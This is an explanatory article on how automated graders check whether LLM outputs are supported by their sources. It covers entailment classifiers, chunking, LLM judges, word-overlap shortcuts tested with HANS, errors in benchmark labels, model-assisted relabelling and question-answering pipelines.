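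### Cutting up long sources

Many classifiers can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the grader has to split a long source into chunks, which can be as small as a single sentence. It scores the claim against each chunk and keeps the highest score.

This fails when a claim combines facts from different chunks. Suppose a summary of the council story says "A budget with more money for roads passed by nine votes to four." The source supports this, but the vote count is in sentence 2 and the road funding is in sentence 3, so neither sentence entails the whole claim. A grader that checks one sentence at a time would probably give the claim a low score and reject it. Two-sentence chunks would help here because the facts are in adjacent sentences, but they wouldn't help if the facts were ten pages apart.

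Godbole and Jia measured the effect of chunking by running Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and again on chunks of about 500 words. The largest loss was on WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia. Among claims with documents longer than one chunk, the share of supported claims that the grader accepted fell from 84.4% with whole documents to 63.3% with chunks. On 8 of 11 datasets, chunking also moved more than 10% of the claims whose word pairs did not all appear in one chunk from accepted to rejected. On every dataset, fewer than 5% of these claims went from rejected to accepted.

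In this test, the share of unsupported claims that the grader rejected rose or stayed level on every dataset when it took the highest score across chunks, even though each extra chunk is another chance to accept a claim wrongly. On one set of news summaries, the share rose from 24.4% to 37.8%, enough to increase balanced accuracy by two points. Chunking therefore shifts errors towards false rejection, and the loss is greatest for outputs that combine distant parts of a document, which is often what users want from a summary.

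Another option is to show the grader only the relevant passages, all together. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source. The model found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when given the full source, and raised slightly more false alarms (3.73 per error-free answer, up from 3.36). The sources were passages retrieved to answer a question. Selection may work less well if the supporting sentences use different words from the claim.

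Giving a grader the whole document does not always improve its accuracy much. On another set of summaries, giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the full article raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the length of the articles limited the gain.

### Asking a language model instead

An LLM judge can perform the same task from a prompt that contains the source and the claim. It needs no special training and can usually read long documents whole. But if it returns only a yes or no, the developer has no threshold to adjust and can make it stricter only by changing the prompt. Some developers instead use the probability the model assigns to "yes" as a score.

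Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, half of them supported. The three judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.775 and 0.795 when they saw the source, and between 0.565 and 0.587 when they didn't. Seeing the source made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini. It also reduced false rejections from 43% of supported claims to 15%. At a balanced accuracy of 0.775 to 0.795, a judge that wrongly rejects 15% of supported claims still accepts between 26% and 30% of unsupported ones.

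These scores are not much higher than those of small classifiers from 2024. The 770-million-parameter MiniCheck model has a published score of 0.750 on the same benchmark, although Kumar and colleagues warn that their sample of 100 claims per dataset allows only a rough comparison. They also tested an entailment classifier without specialised training like MiniCheck's, and it scored only 0.621, even after they organised its scores into a graph of claims and evidence. On a separate set of summaries, the same system flagged 96% of the bad ones but also 92% of the good ones, apparently because it treated paraphrase as a lack of support. On answers that stay closer to their source, it found slightly more errors than Gemini and raised a quarter fewer false alarms.

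Newer judges look better in *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long documents. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the human labels on factual consistency in 90.7% to 91.5% of cases, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.79. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost about 1/39 as much as GPT-5.5. *DocScope* describes the task as largely saturated for frontier judges. However, the annotators' majority agreement rate was only 91.8%, so these labels could hardly show whether one judge was better than another. The result also comes from a single benchmark, and judges can do much worse on other material, as the LLM-AggreFact figures show.

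A judge's accuracy depends on which text it uses as the premise. On one set of news summaries, Kumar and colleagues' judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.769 when it was given the article. Adding a correct, human-written summary of the article lowered this to 0.618 and raised the share of good sentences wrongly rejected from 31% to 70%. A reference summary omits many true details, and the judge apparently treated these as unsupported even though the article contained them. Two repeat runs showed the same effect. However, adding the reference helped on questions with a single correct answer.

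A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show which errors the judge found, and a model asked only for a verdict may miss errors that it would have found if asked to list them. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-405B, to describe every unsupported detail in a summary. In one example, a summary says that Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were both 39, while the source gives Armstrong's age as 38. The best model's F1 score was 0.67. The models often reported omissions as errors, despite instructions to check only what the summary said, and tended to accept details that were true but absent from the source. When the researchers first asked for a yes or no and requested the list only for summaries that failed, the results were usually worse, because the models passed too many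 bad summaries at the first step.

Some graders combine a language model with an entailment classifier. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes an experiment that added more and more factual errors to answers and checked whether each grader's score fell accordingly. LLM judges' scores tracked the added errors less closely than those of more explicit methods. As an alternative to methods that rely on GPT-4o mini, the paper recommends having an open-weight language model split the answer into sentences and an entailment classifier check them. The test rewards finely graded scores, so a judge could do badly on it and still give mostly correct yes-or-no verdicts.

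### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

Two graders with similar leaderboard scores may flag different claims. Godbole and Jia compared the best two on LLM-AggreFact at the time, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4-turbo, which had average balanced accuracies of 77.4% and 76.2%. Of the claims that at least one of the two flagged as unsupported, the share that both flagged was below 50% on 5 of 14 datasets and below 65% on 9.

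Overlap can be low even when both graders are reasonably accurate. Suppose two graders each accept 90% of 950 supported claims and reject 70% of 50 unsupported ones, and their errors are independent. Each flags 130 claims, but only about 34 of the 226 claims flagged by at least one grader are flagged by both, an overlap of 15%. When unsupported claims are rare, most flags are false alarms, and independent false alarms seldom coincide. Consistent with this, Godbole and Jia found less agreement on the nine datasets where fewer than a quarter of the claims were unsupported. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a model gets wrong would therefore study different errors depending on the grader.

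Two graders can also have equal balanced accuracy but opposite tendencies. On ExpertQA, the set of expert questions, for example, GPT-4-turbo leaned towards accepting claims and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B towards rejecting them. On summaries of interviews, GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa, a smaller classifier, both had a balanced accuracy of about 69%. GPT-4-turbo wrongly accepted 59.3% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 3.7% of the supported ones, while MiniCheck-RoBERTa wrongly accepted 37.3% and wrongly rejected 25.1%. Such differences can change which of the graded models appears to make fewer errors.

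Part of this comes from the threshold, which was 0.5 for all the classifiers. A lower threshold would make Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accept more claims on ExpertQA, both supported and unsupported, and bring it closer to GPT-4-turbo. But no single threshold suits every dataset. At 0.5, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B wrongly rejected 46.8% of the supported claims on ExpertQA but only 6.0% on a set of news summaries. It already accepted most of the unsupported claims in those summaries, and a lower threshold would make it accept even more.

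## False entailment and disputed cases

When a grader accepts a claim that annotators marked as unsupported, either the grader or the label may be wrong. If the label is right, the acceptance is a false entailment. The table gives an example of each common cause.

| Cause | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words in a changed relation | The mayor criticised the treasurer. | The treasurer criticised the mayor. |
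| Swapped name or number | Nine members voted in favour and four against. | Nine members voted in favour and five against. |
| Negation | The council did not approve the stadium. | The council did approve the stadium. |
| Planned event reported as done | The airline plans to close its Dublin office in May. | The airline closed its Dublin office in May. |
| The grader's own knowledge | Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. | Marie Curie, a native of Warsaw, shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. |

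Only the claims about the vote and the stadium contradict their sources. The other three are neutral. The treasurer may have criticised the mayor as well, the airline may have carried out its plan, and Curie did come from Warsaw.

### How each mistake arises

The claim about the treasurer has the same words as its source, so a classifier that mostly counts shared words would treat it as a copy. Language models make errors like the one in this claim when they write real summaries. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model summarises a report on a rowing race that Romania won, with the British eight holding off the Netherlands. The model's summary says Britain finished second behind the Netherlands.

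When a claim has one swapped number, most of it still matches the source. Seven of the eight words in the claim about the vote match, so the classifier has to give the eighth enough weight to reject the claim. A number can also be correct but attached to the wrong fact. One news report in *PrefixNLI* describes three women arrested on terrorism charges, only one of whom was charged with trying to join ISIS. A version of Harary and colleagues' grader wrongly accepted a summary in which all three faced that charge.

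Negation can lead classifiers to accept unsupported claims and to reject supported ones. A classifier that gives too little weight to "not" will accept the claim about the stadium. Classifiers also learn to treat negative words as a sign of contradiction. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction in MNLI, the standard set of sentence pairs. The odds of a contradiction are therefore nearly three times as high when the word is present. A classifier trained on MNLI may reject "No member abstained" for this reason, even when the source supports it.

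In the airline example, the source describes the whole event, and a single verb shows that it hasn't happened yet. Some cases need an extra step of reasoning. Harary and colleagues describe a man who enlisted in the US Army, which ended his enlistment before he began basic training. Two graders, one of them a MiniCheck model, failed to reject the claim "A US Army veteran has been arrested". To reject it, a grader must combine the meaning of "veteran", someone who has served, with the evidence in the source that this man never did.

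The claim about Curie is true, but a grader that accepts it without support from the source could also accept a drug's usual dose in the summary of a patient record that gives no dose. The problem is probably worse in larger models, because they store more facts. Harary and colleagues attributed only one of 30 false acceptances to outside knowledge, but their grader has just one billion parameters. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that much larger models tended to accept true details missing from the source.

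### HANS, a test where shared words mislead

Entailment classifiers rely on shared words because this works well on their training data. In MNLI, pairs with many words in common are more often entailments, so a classifier can reduce its training loss by predicting "entailment" whenever the overlap is high. The same predictions raise its score on an ordinary test set, which comes from the same collection of pairs. A high test score therefore can't show whether the classifier has learned to compare meanings.

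McCoy and colleagues built HANS in 2019 to test whether classifiers guess from word overlap. Every claim in HANS consists of words from its premise, but only half of the claims follow from it, so a classifier that guesses from overlap accepts them all and scores 50%. The claims that don't follow come in three types, and the table gives examples in the style of the test. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two classifiers on MNLI and reported the share of these claims that each one rejected, shown in the last two columns.

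| Type | Premise | Claim that does not follow | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: the premise's words in a new arrangement | The judge thanked the lawyer. | The lawyer thanked the judge. | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| Subsequence: an unbroken run of words from the premise | The judge near the lawyers slept. | The lawyers slept. | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| Constituent: a complete clause or phrase from the premise | If the judge resigned, the lawyers celebrated. | The judge resigned. | 5.3% | 40.7% |

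The classifier built on BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, was right about 84% of the time on ordinary MNLI test pairs. On HANS it accepted nearly every claim, whether or not the claim followed, and its overall accuracy was 52.4%, for a J of about 0.05. These are averages over three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The lexical overlap result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points.

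RoBERTa-base is about the same size as BERT-base and learned entailment from the same pairs, but it was pretrained on far more text. Its accuracy on HANS was 74.5%, for a J of 0.49, and the improvement must come mostly from the pretraining. It still accepted 70% of the subsequence claims that didn't follow. Ravuru and Srivastava tested no larger models, so these figures are a poor basis for predicting how a current LLM judge would do on HANS.

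A poor score on HANS suggests that a classifier relies on word overlap, but the classifier may struggle with these sentences for another reason. Ravuru and Srivastava tested directly whether classifiers rely on surface patterns. They had GPT-4o write short programs that detect such patterns, including one that checks whether more than half of the words overlap, and kept ten patterns that predicted a label in MNLI. GPT-4o then rewrote sentence pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell, it had been using the pattern.

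BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Both relied on all three measures of word overlap and on negative words in the claim. Neither clearly relied on the pattern with the highest odds ratio (10.0), in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the claim contains "never" or "no". That test had only 27 pairs, so it could have missed a small effect. The rewriting was also imperfect. A human reviewer checked 50 of the rewritten entailment pairs, and 45 clearly kept their label.

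### Copied wording in real summaries and answers

HANS sentences are short and artificial, and real outputs rarely take all their words from a single sentence. Godbole and Jia, however, used claims from real summaries and long answers. For each kind of task, they sorted the claims into five groups by the share of word pairs that also occur in the source. Five graders caught only about half of the unsupported claims with heavily copied wording. They also rejected more of the supported claims when the share of copied word pairs was low, so they penalised paraphrase.

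The five graders included GPT-4-turbo, which is much larger than BERT, so size alone had not removed the problem by 2024. But this result is weaker evidence than HANS of a reliance on word overlap. An unsupported claim that copies most of its wording from the source probably differs from it in only one small detail, which makes the error harder to catch even for a grader that compares meanings. People would presumably also miss more of these errors than blatant inventions.

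Harary and colleagues' grader judges a sentence while a language model is still writing it, so that the model can be steered away from unsupported words. It counts unfinished text as supported if some sensible completion would be supported. To study the grader's mistakes, the researchers took 30 false acceptances and 30 false rejections from a set of summaries and assigned one main cause to each.

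| Main cause | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Surface wording (much in common with the source, or little) | 10 | 4 |
| Missed inference | 0 | 13 |
| Plain mistake on a clear case | 16 | 6 |
| Unfinished text too short or unclear | 1 | 4 |
| Outside knowledge | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong human label | 2 | 2 |

Surface wording accounted for 33.3% of the false acceptances, and missed inferences accounted for 43.3% of the false rejections. With only 30 cases in each group, the true share for surface wording could plausibly be between 19% and 51%. Over half of the false acceptances were mistakes on clear cases that the researchers could not explain more specifically. A developer who fixed only the known shortcuts would probably leave many false entailments in place.

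### Remedies and how much they help

The easiest remedy is to use the contradiction score too, for example by grading with p_E − p_C instead of p_E alone. If a classifier gives the claim about the vote an entailment probability of 0.60 and a contradiction probability of 0.35, the claim's score drops to 0.25, which is below a threshold of 0.5. Subtraction helps little with the claims about the airline or Curie, because their sources don't contradict them and p_C should therefore be low.

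Subtracting the contradiction probability p_C from the entailment probability p_E also does little to correct confident mistakes. Since p_C can't be larger than 1 − p_E, the new score can't be lower than 2p_E − 1. In Kumar and colleagues' test, claims with marked errors had a median entailment score of 0.986, so at least half of them would still score 0.972 or more.

Another approach changes the training so that the classifier gains less from using shortcuts. In product of experts, a simple model learns to predict the label from surface patterns alone. Its prediction is combined with the main classifier's during training, so the main classifier learns little from pairs the simple model already predicts well and more from the rest. Ravuru and Srivastava's best version also gave more weight to pairs whose label went against a pattern's usual trend. With it, BERT correctly rejected 55.5% of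 the lexical-overlap claims that didn't follow, up from 9.5%, and its overall HANS accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa's HANS accuracy rose less, from 74.5% to 78.6%, and it still accepted 60% of the subsequence claims that didn't follow.

Developers can also train graders on examples of the errors they want to catch. Harary and colleagues began with a grader trained on whole summaries and sentences, then trained it further on two sets. In one, GPT-4 had marked the unsupported phrase in summaries by other models. In the other, GPT-4 had written summaries with one subtle false detail, such as a 170-member parliament where the source gives 120. The F1 score for spotting unsupported text rose from 27.5 to 47.6 on one test set and from 69.8 to 78.1 on another. The F1 score for recognising supported text also rose, so the grader hadn't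 just become stricter.

Part of that gain comes from training on unfinished sentences, which made up most of the tests but were absent from the original grader's training data. On the shortest fragments, the extra training raised F1 from 4.9 to 27.0. But the new grader also did better on complete sentences, where this explanation doesn't apply.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) generated training examples of claims that combine several facts. A language model extracted a fact from a Wikipedia article, wrote a question about it and answered that question from another article. After several rounds, it wrote a claim that depended on all the collected facts. To produce unsupported claims, the researchers removed some of the articles or changed a detail. They added 25,200 of these examples to 57,000 ordinary entailment pairs and trained an eight-billion-parameter model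 on the combined set.

The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

| Test claims | Ordinary pairs only | With multi-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| CoverBench (complex claims about tables and other formats) | 58.5 | 66.0 |
| Hover (claims that need several articles) | 75.6 | 81.0 |
| The 11 datasets of LLM-AggreFact | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| All test claims | 81.1 | 83.8 |

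The gain is largest where a grader has to combine evidence, which suggests that the examples taught the intended skill. The gain also depended on training the model to answer each example both directly and with written reasoning. When Seo and colleagues trained it on the same examples with direct answers only, its overall score was 80.9, no better than without the multi-step examples.

Worked examples in the prompt can improve an LLM judge without further training. Seo and colleagues used nine, which raised GPT-4o's score from 83.3 to 87.3 and that of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, from 85.4 to 88.7. Four alternative sets of examples produced similar gains in the four models tested. A prompt with worked examples is therefore a sensible baseline for any specialised grader, since a comparison that gives the LLM judge only instructions is likely to underrate it.

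### When the human label is wrong

All these measurements treat the human labels as correct. Seo and colleagues checked this assumption on 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. Reading every claim against its source would have taken too long, so they used language models to find the suspicious labels:

1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every claim. For 40% of the claims, at least one of them disagreed with the human label.
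2. GPT-4o-mini checked the dissenting model's reasoning for completeness, logical coherence and faithfulness. Only 344 claims passed all three checks.
3. Two annotators, drawn from five of the paper's authors, read each of these claims with the model's reasoning. They decided whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

If both annotators found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, they counted the original label as wrong, as they did for 117 of the 1,749 claims (6.7%). If both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable, they counted it as a model error, as they did for 68 claims. They classed the other 159 claims (9.1%) as ambiguous. That category holds everything they couldn't settle, so its size depends on how readily they called a point debatable. In the first round they agreed on only 52.4% of the claims, and they rechecked 171 cases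 to rule out careless mistakes.

Of the 68 model errors, 32 came from overlooking a detail of the claim and 25 from misreading the evidence. Only five involved numbers. The sample included only errors with persuasive reasoning, so it may underrepresent careless numerical mistakes.

Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the full datasets. They had already used a language model to discard about 42% of the original examples because the claims could not be verified on their own. One such claim was "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to. So the full datasets probably contain more ambiguous claims than the sample.

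Most of the corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". In the sample from AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, the number of claims labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 after the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous claims. Some acceptances counted as false entailments in earlier tests were therefore probably correct, so published false-acceptance rates on such datasets are likely to be too high.

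### Four kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues sorted the 159 ambiguous claims by main cause. The first two examples in the table are invented, and the other two are based on theirs.

| Kind | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the source is incomplete or only hints at the fact | 37.7% | The source mentions "Mayor Ortiz", and the claim gives her full name. |
| Linguistic: the wording has more than one reading | 29.6% | The source reads "The council discussed the strike on Tuesday", and the claim is that the strike took place on Tuesday. |
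| Knowledge: the verdict depends on a fact outside the source | 20.1% | The source mentions "H2O", and the claim mentions water. |
| Numerical: the verdict depends on how much rounding is acceptable | 10.1% | The source gives 1000.3, and the claim gives 1000. |

The remaining 2.5% fit none of these. One claim can also be ambiguous in several ways. In one example from a football report, the verdict depended on whether "Red Devils" and "United" both meant Manchester United. A grader that links the nickname to the club will accept the claim, while an annotator who doesn't know the nickname may reject it. Seo and colleagues filed this under knowledge, but readers also had to work out which club "United" meant.

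More careful annotators could not settle most of these cases, because the disagreement is about the rule, not the facts. A hospital may want every rounded number flagged, while the editor of a news digest would not. A developer can write such a rule into the prompt, and worked examples can have a similar effect. GPT-4o accepted 83% of the contextually ambiguous claims when given only instructions and 67% when also given the nine examples. Neither rate is the correct one, but leaving the rule unstated makes one judge look stricter than another for no good reason.

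### What the cleaned labels did to the ranking

Seo and colleagues put the ambiguous claims into a set called GrayFacts and the other 1,590, with their labels corrected, into one called ClearFacts. They then scored nine graders on the claims before and after the clean-up, leaving out the four models that had flagged the suspicious labels. The seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth.

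| Grader | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 on ClearFacts | Gain | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 10.0 | 1 → 1 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 12.7 | 3 → 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 12.1 | 4 → 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 12.0 | 5 → 4 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 7.8 | 2 → 5 |

The difference in gains is more informative than the exact rank, since only half a point separated fourth place from sixth. Every grader scored higher on the cleaned labels, but o1 gained about five points more than MiniCheck, a small specialised grader. A developer using the original labels would have concluded that MiniCheck was slightly better than o1, when on the cleaned labels it was about four points worse.

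Against the original GrayFacts labels, o1 scored 9.4, Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5 and MiniCheck scored 30.9, all worse than random guessing. The way Seo and colleagues selected the claims is enough to explain these low scores. A claim could enter GrayFacts only if at least one of the four flagging models disagreed with its label, so similar models will tend to disagree with it too. MiniCheck resembles the flagging models less and matches the original labels more often. The benchmarks may also label ambiguous cases by different conventions, as Seo and colleagues suggest. Because of how the claims were selected, though, the GrayFacts scores shouldn't be read as a measure of how well a grader handles ambiguity.

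### Does a model-assisted clean-up favour models?

The same selection affects the corrected labels, because a human label could be replaced only with a verdict that one of the four models had already given. If the annotators and all four models made the same mistake, nobody rechecked the claim.

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 wrong labels. The flagging models judge 60 of those claims correctly and repeat the annotators' mistake on the other 40. Even a perfect reviewer who sees only the disputed claims will correct 60 labels and leave 40 wrong. A better grader that judges all 100 claims correctly will then be marked wrong on 40 of them, while the flagging models will be marked wrong on none.

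Leaving the four models out of the ranking removes the most obvious unfairness. But o1 comes from the same company as two of the excluded models, and other ranked models belong to the same family as a third, so they may share some of the excluded models' blind spots. Seo and colleagues left the labels of undisputed claims unchanged because early checks suggested that few were bad, and if that is right, the distortion is small. The annotators also read the model's reasoning before they decided, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

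*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) later avoided this by hiding the model's verdict. It tested a factuality grader that searches for evidence online and judges whether a claim is true. The test used 200 sentences from ExpertQA, half labelled "definitely correct" and half "definitely incorrect". The grader disagreed with 90 of the labels. The researchers set aside 14 of these because the sentences made no checkable claim, such as a suggestion that the user narrow down the question. Experts in the closest field then relabelled a sample of 30 from the remaining 76, without seeing the original label or the grader's verdict.

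The experts sided with the grader in 28 of the 30 cases. In one, the grader had rejected the claim that an in-memory database keeps everything in memory and "does not persist data on disk". ExpertQA's label was "correct", but many such databases do save data to disk. With a sample of 30, the true share of such disputes in which experts would side with the grader could plausibly be from 79% to 98%.

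This is strong evidence that many of the disputed ExpertQA labels were wrong, but it doesn't show that the grader is right 93% of the time. Nobody re-examined the 110 sentences where the grader and the label agreed, and both could be wrong on some of them. The experts were also allowed to use language models. If they relied heavily on these models, some of their agreement with the grader may just be agreement between models.

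The grader did less well on SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with evidence. It disagreed with 29 of 188 labels, but in 12 of those cases the dataset's evidence didn't justify the label. For example, annotators had marked the claim that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer" as supported by a study that found no convincing link for the gene's common variants. The same study reported a possible increase in risk with a rare mutation, so it didn't support a claim about the whole gene.

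In the other 17 disputes, where the original label came with adequate evidence, experts compared the two sides' reasoning without knowing which was which. They favoured the label in six cases and the grader in four, and couldn't decide in seven. *DeepFact* nevertheless estimates the grader's corrected accuracy at 94.7%, up from 84.6%. That estimate counts all 12 cases of inadequate evidence in the grader's favour and assumes the grader was right in 40% of the undecided cases, the same rate as in the ten that the experts decided. The ExpertQA sentences have no evidence attached to support their labels, so the experts had less to weigh against the grader's view.

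The best evidence that model assistance improves labels comes from claims whose answers the researchers knew in advance. In another part of *DeepFact*, they hid 143 such claims, 120 of them with a planted error, among sentences from long AI-written research reports. Specialists with doctoral-level training labelled 60.8% of the claims correctly on their own. They then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three successively stronger graders, and after the third review they were right on 90.9%. Since the correct answers didn't depend on any grader's verdict, the labels had become more accurate, not merely closer to the models' verdicts.

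The first review also shows how models can mislead people. When a specialist had been wrong and the grader was right, the specialist switched to the correct answer about 80% of the time. When the specialist had been right and the grader was wrong, the specialist switched to the wrong answer about 17% of the time. On these claims the reviews corrected far more errors than they introduced, but when both the specialist and the grader had been wrong, the specialist never found the correct answer.

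A model-assisted clean-up therefore probably favours models somewhat, even when most of its corrections are right. *DeepFact* warns that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to the reasoning style and search habits of the models involved. Its maintainers plan to have experts recheck the labels whenever the accumulated changes exceed 5% of them. A developer could also have annotators review a random sample of the claims on which the models and the original labels agree, without showing them the shared verdict. The developer could then use the error rate in that sample to estimate how many mistakes the clean-up had missed.

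## Checking consistency with questions and answers

An entailment classifier scores a claim as a whole, while other graders compare answers to questions. Papers use "consistency" or "factuality" for three such checks, although each measures something different.

| Check | What it compares | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering pipeline | answers to one question, from the output and from its source | the source supports that detail |
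| Reference-answer grading | a model's short answer and a reference answer | the answer is right, if the reference is |
| Self-agreement | several answers from the same model | the model's answer is stable |

### Turning a summary into questions

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built an early pipeline called QAGS. It grades a news summary in four steps:

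1. A parser picks out the names and noun phrases in the summary.
2. A question generator writes questions that have these phrases as their answers, and the pipeline keeps the 20 most probable ones.
3. A question-answering model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
4. The pipeline scores how many words the two answers share, then averages the scores.

In one example, a summary of a rugby report says Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season, but in the report Joel Moon did. The question "Who scored their first try of the season?" therefore gets the answer "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the report. The mismatch also shows the user where the error is, which a single entailment score does not.

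A grader might generate three questions from the summary "The mayor resigned after the council approved the budget", one for each noun phrase. The source says only that the mayor threatened to resign.

| Question | Answer from the summary | Correct answer from the source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who resigned? | the mayor | none | 0 |
| Who approved the budget? | the council | the council | 1 |
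| What did the council approve? | the budget | the budget | 1 |

The average is 0.67, so the summary would pass a threshold of 0.5 even though every step worked correctly. The question-answering model may also make a mistake. "The mayor" appears next to "threatened to resign" in the source, and a model that picks out a likely name may give it as the answer to "Who resigned?" The summary then scores 1, the same as a fully supported one.

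### Where a wrong detail gets through

The mistake in the mayor's summary is in the verb. The question "What did the mayor do?" would expose it, but QAGS would not generate that question because its answer is not a noun phrase. Using more questions helps, but the gains shrink. On one set of news summaries, the correlation between QAGS scores and human judgments was 0.42 with five questions, 0.55 with 20 and 0.58 with 50.

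Some outputs yield no usable question. *Q2*, by Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, applied a similar pipeline to dialogue systems that answer from a Wikipedia passage. About 20% of randomly chosen responses yielded no valid question, often because they were small talk, and for these the pipeline used an entailment classifier instead. Other questions are about things that aren't facts from the source. One response said that purple was "my favorite color" and lies between red and blue. The pipeline generated the question "What is purple?" with "my favorite color" as the expected answer, and marked down the response even though it had used its source correctly.

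**Unanswerable questions.** If the output invents a detail, the source usually doesn't answer a question about it. *QuestEval* (2021) therefore uses a question-answering model that can return "unanswerable". *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives such questions a score of 0, but first checks that the summary itself answers them. Without this check, a garbled question that no text could answer would lower a good summary's score. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues found that question generation and the detection of unanswerable questions mattered most to a pipeline's accuracy.

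Honovich and colleagues tested two dialogue systems and counted how often their model found no answer in the source. This happened with 55% and 62% of the questions from inconsistent responses, and with 15% and 10% of those from consistent ones. Many of the unanswered questions from consistent responses are presumably false alarms. When the model did find an answer to a question from an inconsistent response, that does not always mean it missed an error, since a response with one invented detail usually has supported ones too.

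A correct summary can lose points when the question-answering model makes a mistake. For example, a source may say that nine council members voted for the budget and four against, but the model answers "How many voted against?" with "nine". A better question-answering model doesn't necessarily make a better grader. Wang and colleagues tried three, and the one with the highest score on a standard reading test had the lowest correlation with human judgments on one set of summaries (0.51, against 0.55 for the model with the lowest test score).

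**Comparing the answers.** Counting shared words gives no credit when one answer is "LA" and the other is "Los Angeles". Honovich and colleagues instead attach each answer to the question and use an entailment classifier to check whether the source's question-answer pair supports the output's. With a threshold of 0.5, this raised the share of consistent responses accepted by the pipeline from 55.2% to 67.9%, but also raised the share of inconsistent responses wrongly accepted from 9.0% to 13.3%.

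Errors accumulate along the pipeline. Suppose that question generation, answering and comparison each work 90% of the time and fail independently. All three work for only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the questions. Some failures are harmless, because a wrong answer from the source will still differ from an invented name in the summary. But if every failure caused a mismatch, and the grader required a match on all of five questions, it would pass only 21% of fully supported summaries.

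Averaging avoids this but hides single errors. *TRUE* describes a report that French police had interviewed the politician François Fillon and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work. The generated text said that she had "worked illegally". Most questions still got matching answers, so the score was high.

### Comparison with entailment classifiers

Early papers disagreed about whether question answering or entailment worked better. Honovich and colleagues' question-answering pipeline classified 77.3% of their labelled responses correctly, against 65.3% for an entailment classifier given the whole response. Fabbri and colleagues' question-answering method also beat the best entailment grader they tested. But the classifier in Honovich and colleagues' comparison was a weak baseline because it was trained on SNLI, the set of pairs based on image captions.

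*TRUE* made a fairer comparison in 2022 by building both a Q2 pipeline and an entailment classifier from T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, averaged over nine datasets.

| Grader | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| T5 entailment classifier | 0.815 |
| SUMMAC (entailment on sentence pairs) | 0.814 |
| Q2 pipeline | 0.807 |
| QuestEval pipeline | 0.714 |
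| Average of the scores of the top three | 0.860 |

The top three graders have similar average scores, but their scores can differ more on individual datasets. On a set of heavily reworded news summaries, the T5 classifier scored 0.838 and Q2 scored 0.709. On a set of dialogue responses, Q2 scored 0.861 and the T5 classifier 0.777. The early disagreement is less surprising given that the best grader depends on the test set and on the models inside each grader. *TRUE* did not test any LLM judges, so its results can't show whether a pipeline would still improve one.

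### Grading a short answer against a reference

When a benchmark asks short factual questions, the grader can compare the model's answer with a reference answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced one such benchmark, SimpleQA, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 questions, according to *HalluLens* (2025). Each should have a single, indisputable answer, and Wei and colleagues chose questions that were hard for GPT-4. An LLM judge marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" is a separate grade because a model that admits it doesn't know is more useful than one that guesses wrongly.

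Exact string matching is a poor way to compare answers. It would reject "William Jefferson Clinton" when the reference is "Bill Clinton", or "Outstanding Paper" when the question asks which award a paper won and the reference is "Outstanding Paper Award". An LLM judge can recognise these matches, but it can also wrongly match similar names, such as "John Adams" and "John Quincy Adams", who were different presidents.

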